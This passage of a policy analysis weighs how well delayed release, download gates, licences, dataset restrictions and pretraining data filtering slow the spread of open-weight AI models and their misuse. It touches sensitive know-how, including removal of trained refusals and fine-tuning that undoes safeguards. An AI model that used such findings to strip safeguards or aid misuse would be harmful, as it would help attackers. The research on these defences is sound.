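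Both might count as "moderately capable", yet gates would affect them differently. A check on institutional membership could let the researcher through, since the researcher does belong to a university. A two-week review would take longer than the criminals' plan, although they might use a weaker model instead. The same source cites records of American terrorism cases in which about one plot in five took ten days or less to plan, so even short delays could matter for impulsive attackers, but patient ones can wait.

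### When a head start helps

A defender-first window gives defenders the model before attackers, but it protects people only once someone has found the flaws, written and tested the fixes, and persuaded people to install them. Early access therefore may not avoid the choice between helping defenders and helping attackers.

Commey therefore counts a window as successful only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) per year and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the probability of success is

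μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if they had unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. A longer window increases only the second.

In Commey's examples, faster deployment would help defenders far more than a longer window. In the cautionary example, defenders take two years on average to deploy (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months to find a substitute (λ_S = 4). A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely help because the first part of the formula limits success to one in nine. At the baseline values, defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and adversaries about a year, so a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time, and no extension can raise that above 72%.

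Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about head starts. They model a race between an attacker and a defender over each software flaw, in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a published fix. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Because the defender has more to do, giving both sides a better AI model at once doesn't help the defender much. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the modeled frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind, it fell to 0.26.

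Landolt and colleagues then varied their estimates of what each model can do, and giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80–95% of the draws. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did give to selected partners first, they calculated an ideal window of 24 weeks for two flaws and 12 weeks for one. The capability estimates came from GPT-5.1, prompted to play five kinds of security expert, so the percentages describe how much those simulated experts disagreed.

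The two models differ mainly in whether the attacker can find a substitute. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker gets the stronger model only when the developer publishes it, which guarantees the defender a head start. In Commey's model, the attacker may find one elsewhere before then. Putting the 24-week window into Commey's formula gives a 58% chance of success at the baseline values and about 10% in the cautionary example. Coverage also matters, because the selected defenders in Commey's baseline have slightly less than half the reach that defenders would have after a public release. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model.

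In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner disputes another assumption of both models, that defenders need the AI model to protect anything. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and many of the suggested uses for it require no access to the model, such as teaching power grid operators what to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Where such preparation matters most, a gate hinders defenders less than Commey's formulas imply. The buffer is temporary, though, and does no good if nobody uses it to prepare.

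### Which policy comes out best

Commey's full simulation gives each policy a welfare score. It adds up the benefits of access, then subtracts the harm from attacks and misuse and a one-off loss for anything irreversible. Later years count for less. At the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. Commey capped the window at two years, and the 1.72-year result is too close to that cap to serve as a recommendation.

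Any of the four policies can rank first, depending on the inputs. When opportunistic misuse is very low, minimally restricted weights do best, because safeguards then hinder legitimate work and deter hardly anyone. Safeguarded weights do best when misuse is moderate, and the window does best when misuse is higher. Controlled access does best only when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

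Commey ran the simulation with 2,048 different combinations of thirteen inputs to see how often each result occurs. Commey used three sets of input ranges: narrow, reference and wide.

| Policy | Share of points where it scores best, reference ranges | Same, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
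| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The table's 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is the share of points at which that policy scores best. Commey spread the points evenly through ranges chosen by hand. The figure would be the probability that the policy is right only if every point were equally likely to describe the real world, and nobody has evidence for that.

The choice of ranges alone greatly changes how often controlled access is best. It is best at 7.7% of points with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, where it almost draws level with safeguarded open weights. In the reference run, nearly a fifth of the window's wins were also tiny, at less than 0.01 units of welfare.

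Within the reference run, the share for controlled access rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse. It falls only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries' substitution, and from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed everyday benefits of open access grow. Commey's formulas mostly concern how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, but in these runs that speed affects the case for a gate less than opportunistic misuse or the everyday benefits of open access do.

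Commey also tried adding a delay between downloading the weights and using them effectively. With the other inputs at baseline, immediate safeguarded release then beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Commey gives the open policies a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall released weights. The baseline penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. Safeguarded weights beat controlled access by 0.347 at the baseline, so raising their penalty to about 0.73 would reverse that result. If the penalty is high enough, controlled access beats immediate release even when adversaries can find a substitute instantly. Controlled access can also cause lasting losses, for instance if attackers compromise the provider that everyone depends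 on, but the baseline sets those to zero.

This harm could be greatest in biology. An open letter from technology companies, published by Microsoft (2026), calls for a strong open AI ecosystem in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. In Commey's terms, μ would be very low and the irreversible loss enormous. Amodei wants each model tested before release to determine whether access would favour attackers or defenders, but such tests can't show how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

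Shevlane and Dafoe had already listed three conditions for defenders to make use of published knowledge: a fix has to exist, enough people have to work on it, and it has to be easy to spread. Software flaws usually meet all three, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble the lock problem. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

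Their examples are hard to compare with Commey's results because most of Commey's inputs have no measured values. These include how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute, how many attackers would appear only if a model were public, and how often access leads defenders to deploy working protection. Commey also keeps some assumptions fixed in every run. The most important is that minimally restricted weights bring more everyday benefit than safeguarded weights, which bring more than the window, except at one extreme of the wide ranges, where the differences vanish.

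Shevlane and Dafoe would also object to including other developers' releases in λ. They argued that researchers should set aside the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Commey's approach suits a single developer that can't influence its rivals. A government writing one rule for all developers in its territory should use a lower λ, because the rule would remove some substitutes.

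## Do conditions on downloading keep a model from spreading?

Conditions on downloading a model control who gets it only until someone who has met them shares the file. This happened to Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, a week after its release. Developers still gate their weights, some of them only to record that each user accepted the rules or to have a list of people to contact when they fix a fault.

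### From request to file

On Hugging Face, a new model has no gate unless its developer switches one on. Anyone who then wants the files must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that the developer can also ask for details such as the user's employer, country or intended use, or have the user tick a box promising, for example, not to use the model commercially, but is responsible for checking the answers.

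Developers, rather than Hugging Face, decide who can download a gated model. Approval is automatic by default, so users get the files as soon as they share their details. If the developer chooses manual approval, each request stays pending until the developer accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user can't apply again. Developers can also vet people elsewhere and use a program to send their decisions to Hugging Face. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2, sending applicants to a form on its own website. At least one developer uses the same method to release a model after payment.

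Each approval covers one person, so twenty colleagues have to make twenty requests. Organisations with a paid plan can bundle several models and datasets behind a single request. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, approval then covers everything in the bundle, including items the organisation adds later. This means a reviewer can approve someone for a model before it exists and before anyone knows how dangerous it will be.

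The developer can download a log of each applicant's username, full name, email address, request status and time of request, but the log doesn't record what applicants do with the model. The developer can also withdraw an applicant's approval at any time without notice, but this only stops that person from downloading the files again. If they have already uploaded a copy to their own page, that page has no gate unless they add one.

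### A light gate and a reviewed one

The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 has a light gate. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) says the gate is meant to record that users accept the use policy and to reach the people running the model with updates. The second purpose addresses a weakness of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install an update. A list of email addresses at least lets the developer tell users that an update exists.

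The Apertus team doesn't rely on the gate to prevent misuse. Before release, they tested versions of the model with its trained refusals removed, because anyone with the weights could remove them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited capability. The team also chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets recipients pass the weights on, so an ungated copy of Apertus can be legal.

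Meta reviews requests to download its Llama models. Users fill in a form and accept the licence, and Meta's *Hugging Face* page says that the review can take up to a few days. The review lets Meta refuse people, which an automatic gate doesn't. But it delays approved users by only a few days, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company can't see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. Partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also distribute Llama, so a stricter review on Hugging Face would achieve little unless every partner adopted it too.

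### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications for access from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. It would decide case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked large computers and to prevent misuse.

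Meta's LLaMA was valuable enough to be worth leaking. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it beat GPT-3 on each of 20 tests. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central server. This was just a week after Meta began taking requests for access, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

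Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) accused a single GitHub project of hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to that project and every copy of it, 403 repositories in all. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced an investigation of one hosted copy and asked Meta and the person who had posted it to respond in public.

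These requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites, but a torrent has no central host that can remove the file. By then people had also adapted the model to run on ordinary hardware. One person ran the largest version on a single data-centre processor, and another ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the leak predictable and asking how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered hosted access instead (U.S. Senate, 2023). They could trace only slight harm to LLaMA itself. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators' more serious examples, including pornographic fakes and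 malware, involved Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. But they were writing only three months after the leak, which left little time to find harm, and LLaMA was far weaker than today's open-weight models.

The senators' question about numbers matters because a single recipient can end the gate for everyone. Suppose that each of n recipients has the same small probability p of sharing the file, and that they act independently. The probability that nobody shares it is

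(1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, it stays private 95% of the time with 50 recipients, 37% of the time with 1,000, and less than 1% of the time with 5,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and better vetting would lower the chance of a leak. But a developer who wants thousands of researchers to have the weights can't expect the weights to stay with them. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to a much wider public and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

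### How many copies sit outside the gate?

People who have legitimately downloaded a gated model often compress it or convert it to another format, then publish the result on their own pages, so most gated models can spread without a dramatic leak.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. In a sample of the most popular models, gated ones accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Models that only required users to accept conditions made up 2.4%, and those that also required users to share information made up 1.2%. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads.

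In Longpre and colleagues' data on Hugging Face downloads, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025, with 1% of the total. Meta's own gated version did not make the top ten, so the repackaged model was downloaded more often than the original. They count each user at most once a day, but some of those downloads may still come from software that fetches the model automatically.

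Repackaging has become normal for popular models. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in a format used to run models on people's own machines, and found that 61 of the 100 most popular language models were available from at least two independent publishers. *ZipLLM* (2025) found that about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of another file, often because users had re-uploaded a model unchanged.

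None of these studies separates copies of gated models from copies of models that were already open. Nobody has published a count of ungated copies of gated models, or an estimate of how many people got a model elsewhere after a developer refused them. The count would not be hard to make, since most repackagers name the original model on their pages, and Wang and Buyya used those names to group their files. The existing evidence shows that ungated copies are easy to make and that repackaged models are popular, but not what share of gated models is available in ungated copies.

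### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. With LLaMA, outsiders got hold of the file itself. With AlphaFold 3, they built their own versions, and they did it within months:

- **8 May 2024:** DeepMind described the model in the journal *Nature* without releasing its code or weights. Scientists could use it through a website for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and without the freedom to test new drug molecules.
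- **Mid-May:** More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter objecting that nobody could properly check or build on the results. DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months.
- **Late August:** The Chinese company Baidu reported that its own version, HelixFold3, was about as accurate on common kinds of molecule. It made the weights available for non-commercial use.
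- **9 September:** Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1. On a standard test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, it reported a success rate of 77%, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.
- **11 November:** DeepMind published the code. It offered the weights only to academics, who had to apply, and only for non-commercial use.
- **17 November:** Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a comparable model whose licence allows commercial use.

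The delay differed between users. An academic who wanted to run such a model on a laboratory's own computers could get a substitute from Baidu in less than four months, while DeepMind's release took six. DeepMind's licence still bars drug companies from using AlphaFold 3 commercially, but they could run Boltz-1 on their own machines about six months after the original paper. By the time DeepMind made its model available for download, the conditions on access withheld little from anyone who could use the alternatives.

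DeepMind's secrecy may have spurred its rivals. It certainly gave them potential users, since a thousand scientists had just said publicly that they wanted a version they could run, and drug companies had a commercial reason to want one too. The *Nature* paper also gave rivals a detailed account of the method, something the developers of GPT-3's successors had likewise found valuable.

But some of these groups would probably have built a rival anyway. Baidu had already produced versions of earlier AlphaFold models, and Chai Discovery existed to build models of this kind. Academics had reproduced AlphaFold 2 even though anyone could download its weights, because DeepMind had withheld the code needed to train it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if DeepMind had released everything in May. The safest conclusion is that withholding the weights delayed well-equipped groups by at most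 about four months, and that several of them spent money and computing power building much the same thing.

The conditions on downloading AlphaFold 3 were more useful for protecting DeepMind's business than for keeping the model from spreading. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs with the model, and the licence still stops law-abiding competitors from using the same weights. Those competitors now have good alternatives, so this advantage is smaller than it was in May 2024.

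### Rules that travel with the file

After someone downloads a model, the developer can still rely on its licence. Llama's terms ban using the model to operate critical infrastructure such as an electricity grid, and require anyone who redistributes it to include a copy of the licence. Meta's Llama 4 policy also forbids spam, impersonation and fake reviews. Businesses that could lose a lot in court will usually follow such rules.

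Many other people lose track of the rules or ignore them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tracked licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the developer replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences also tend to become more permissive when people build one model from another, including from models that began under the Llama licence or Google's Gemma licence, which explicitly requires people to pass its terms on.

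Much of this is probably carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in software applications, so many of these mistakes are fixable. The original terms may still bind people after someone removes the label, but they can't deter a person who downloads the relabelled model without knowing about them.

To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. Reported military use of Llama shows how hard this is. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. It became public because the researchers had described their work in a paper. *Beyond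 the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation as evidence that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on them. That is right for a foreign army, which has little to fear from an American company's lawyers, but licences may still restrain businesses.

Enforcement is easier when the offending model is on a public platform. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned "Xi singing" model after staff decided that people were using it for political purposes, which violated a custom licence on one of its components. Hugging Face could act because the model was publicly visible and hosted on its own servers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that, after an open release, identity checks and monitoring have to move to such platforms and to the companies that run the models for others.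 Neither the platforms nor these companies can control a copy on a private computer.

Meta has also relaxed its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models, which it had little means of enforcing. Since Llama 3.1, it has allowed such training, but developers who distribute the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Complying takes little effort, but Meta still has no easy way to detect developers who leave the name out.

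### Tracing where a model came from

A developer who suspects that someone has copied a model first has to show that the two models are related. Comparing digital fingerprints of whole files identifies exact duplicates with practical certainty, but it misses most repackaged models because even a small change alters the fingerprint. Wang and Buyya looked at 738 cases in which several publishers offered the same model with the same type of compression. In 98.1% of them, no two publishers' files were identical.

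The contents still resemble one another closely. In the pairs that differed most, Wang and Buyya could align about 91% of the data, and typically 81% of the aligned bytes were identical. They wanted to speed up downloads, but their result shows why researchers who trace models compare the weights themselves.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test for this. It estimates how likely two sets of weights would be to look so similar if they had been trained separately from different random starting points. Among all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test identified every related pair, and it still worked after substantial fine-tuning. But the investigator needs both sets of weights, and a company that has secretly built a product on someone else's model is unlikely to hand over its weights.

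Another test needs only the suspect model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena check whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of those derived from a given original, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derived from it. That is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate, but up to one accusation in ten would be false. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

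Asking a model who made it is unreliable. Xu and colleagues report that when Apertus 1.5 is asked this, its answers sometimes name another company, especially in less common languages. They checked the data used in the later stages of its training and found nothing that would teach it to do this. They suspect it learned this from text written by other models.

All these methods identify the original model, not the person who shared it. To trace that person, the developer would have to hide a different mark, known as a watermark, in the weights of each recipient's copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists watermarking as a way to recognise copies even after someone has modified them, but recognising a model is easier than proving which recipient leaked it. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer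 had leaked a watermarked copy of one of Mistral's models. He did not say whether the watermark had revealed who leaked it. By then the file was public, so identifying the source could only discourage future leaks.

### Who is stopped, slowed or identified

A condition on downloading affects people differently depending on whether they care about the licence, whether they can build a substitute and whether an ungated copy already exists.

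| Who wants the model | While no ungated copy exists | Once one exists |
|---|---|---|
| A law-abiding company outside the licence terms | Stopped | Still stopped from using that model, but free to use a substitute |
| An opportunist with little skill or money | Stopped, if a reviewer refuses them; otherwise slowed by minutes or days | Barely slowed |
| A well-equipped rival laboratory | Slowed until it can build its own, about four months for AlphaFold 3 | Free to study the weights, though using them commercially carries legal risk |
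| A foreign state agency | Slowed until it finds a way to get the file or builds its own | Not slowed |
| An approved user who later breaks the rules | Identified, if the details they gave are true | Identified only as one of the people who had access |

Gates affect opportunists most, but an automatic gate requires little more of them than filling out a form. Manual review can stop them only until an approved recipient shares the weights, which becomes more likely with each approval.

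A gate also stops honest researchers if their applications are rejected, because they won't risk their careers by using a leaked copy. A fraudster may already be running a leaked copy.

Identifying downloaders is the most lasting effect of a gate, since the developer keeps the list of names after losing control of the file. It deters only people who believe that what they later do with the file could be traced to them. An automatic gate may collect only a username and an email address. Verifying identities would make being traced seem more likely to people who download from the developer, but it would not identify anyone who gets the file from them.

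## Does restricting datasets slow replication?

Restricting a dataset may slow people who want to build a model similar to a published one, or keep some dangerous knowledge out of the published model, depending on the kind of restriction. It doesn't stop anyone from copying a model whose weights are already public. People discussing "closed data" often mix up three kinds of restriction.

| Measure | What outsiders can still get | What it might slow |
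|---|---|---|
| Keeping the training data secret | The finished model, if its weights are public | Retraining the model from scratch |
| Gating or withdrawing a published dataset | Earlier copies, and models already trained on it | Training new models on the data |
| Removing hazardous material before training | The whole model, without some of its knowledge | Restoring the missing knowledge |

### Secret training data

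Developers of popular models now disclose much less about their training data than they used to. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads there. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data the developer had disclosed and made available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Models whose developers named their data without releasing it had only 2.9% of downloads in 2025.

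These figures are shares of downloads, so they show what people use, which may differ from what the typical developer does. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of small models that sort or search text. People have since moved to much larger models that generate text or images, which may explain part of the fall. Some developers also probably fail to disclose their data out of carelessness. Models with no documented licence rose from 17.3% to 31.2% of downloads, and a developer who doesn't bother to state a licence has little reason to hide a dataset.

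Keeping datasets secret seems to have slowed competitors very little. Collecting text took only a small part of the budgets of GPT-3's successors, and open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months, even though their developers lack access to the closed models' data. Distillation also weakens secrecy, since training on a model's answers transfers some of what that model learned from its developer's data.

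Keeping a dataset secret or gating access to it delays people only until they find a substitute, and substitutes for web text are easy to find. Laboratory measurements and problems written by experts are harder to replace, because a rival may have to pay for the same work again. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, add that outsiders can't easily judge what a biological model could do with proprietary or state-controlled data. Secrecy about such data could slow a rival but also leave governments unsure what the owner can build.

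Restricting datasets hinders outside scrutiny more clearly than it hinders competitors. Researchers who can't see the data can't check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous material from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they tested the result.

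### Gated and withdrawn datasets

Restricting access to a dataset works like restricting access to model weights, and fails in the same way once somebody shares the file. Health and genome archives often make researchers apply and wait, and some language communities license their recordings under terms they set themselves. Such restrictions have a fair chance of working if they are in place before anyone outside has the data, but withdrawing a dataset that is already public is far less effective.

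The classic evidence comes from face recognition. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. The owners of two of these datasets had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, about ten million photographs from the web, and DukeMTMC, video of people walking around Duke University. Both remained available in derivative datasets that other researchers had made by cleaning or relabelling the originals, and papers continued to use them. Models trained on the withdrawn photographs also stayed online.

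In December 2023 the German non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned images on the web, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it linked to images of child sexual abuse. LAION published a cleaned version the following August. Developers had long since trained models on the original, including the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used part of it. The company Runway deleted its page for that model in August 2024, but other people had copies. In Longpre and colleagues' data, a re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the second most downloaded of all models created on Hugging Face in the following year, with 2.4% of downloads. Another copy, labelled as an archive, had 1.1%. Software that fetches models automatically may account for some of these downloads, but the model was plainly still easy to get after the deletion.

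Thiel could find the abuse images because LAION's index was public. A company that had scraped the same images in secret would not have faced that inspection and might never have had to withdraw its dataset.

Withdrawing a dataset does little to slow replication, because those who already have the data keep it and others can usually find a derivative. Withdrawal can still benefit the people pictured in the data, since it stops the original owner from distributing their pictures and gives careful institutions a reason to stop using them.

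### Sorting biological data by hazard

Biologists publish enormous amounts of data, most of it harmless, so restricting all of it would obstruct a lot of research to prevent misuse of a small part. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, would apply different controls to different data. Its "Biosecurity Data Levels", numbered 0 to 4, are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling germs. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. Controls would tighten as data became more useful for teaching a model to design or enhance a dangerous virus. The strictest controls would apply to measurements that connect a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, which vetted researchers would use in a secure computing environment.

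Restricting access to new measurements is a sensible way to slow replication, because they may exist in only one laboratory. Anyone who wants a substitute has to repeat the experiments, which takes equipment, trained people and often years. Restrictions can do much less about measurements that have already been published, or about public genetic sequences, which have been copied many times.

Trump and colleagues argue that large collections of genomes, even from organisms that no regulator worries about, may add to a model's dangerous abilities once a developer combines them. This is a problem for any scheme that grades datasets one at a time, because each collection could deserve a low level by itself. A regulator would have to look at everything a developer has gathered, and developers increasingly keep that secret.

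### Removing knowledge before training

Under the third measure, a developer removes hazardous material from the training data and then publishes the weights for anyone to download without filling in a form. The developer hopes that people can copy the model freely because it never learned that material.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and AISI, ran the most thorough open test of this idea. They trained several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific and instructional material. They trained one model on the unfiltered data for comparison. For the others, they filtered out text about risky biology.

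Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for key terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise suspicion, and go straight into the training data.
2. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads each remaining document and judges whether it holds the unwanted knowledge or is ordinary science that happens to use the same words.

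The strong version of the filter skips the second stage and discards every document the first stage flags, which removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later material. A weaker version used the classifier on the later material and removed 5.0% of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so it is practical for a developer who is already training a model. The researchers added to the filtered data so that every model trained on the same amount.

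O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions cover facts related to biological weapons that are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that nobody should publish. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also put 1,076 questions in a harder form, in which the model never sees the options side by side.

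The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but still got some questions right. Circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

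### How well the missing knowledge stays missing

The more important test for an open-weight model is whether its safeguards survive when someone alters it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update to the weights). The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the subjects the filter had removed, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards.

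Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that wasn't meant to undo it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, as a company might do with its own documents, circuit breaking soon lost its effect, but the filtered models did not regain the knowledge they lacked. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm, but can remove a safeguard by accident before passing the model on.

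O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Someone with the skill and computers to run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those cover only the harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Researchers also have to apply for the documents used in this experiment. Removing material from training data therefore relies partly on restricting datasets, because the effect lasts longer if the material is hard to find elsewhere. The team published its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

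Removing facts from the training data also has the weakness that a model can still use those facts if somebody supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. The model may add little in such a case, since a person who can find the paper can read it. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

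The team also tried training models on documents containing false biology, reasoning that false information might be harder to correct than missing information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

It is unclear how far the results apply to leading models. The test models were small and weak even for their size, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. They weren't trained as chatbots, and nobody tested whether they could help with practical laboratory work. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering can keep facts out of a model and make them slow to put back, but not how much safer it would make a public frontier model.

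### Moonshot's attempt with hacking

Moonshot tried removing training data for a far stronger model, with a less impressive result. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

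Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

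Other tests also showed a large improvement. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, scored Kimi K3 at 32%. A table in the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (IT之家) lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7 on the same benchmark and leading closed models between 83 and 100. The scores come from different testers, so the size of the jump is approximate. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above every other open-weight model on its hacking tests, and that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds.

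The cut looks even smaller when judged by marginal risk. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, so anyone who wanted the lost skill could get almost half of it back by switching to that model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what existing models could already do. It could have met that standard with a much weaker cut, or perhaps with none, given how far ahead the best closed models were on ExploitBench.

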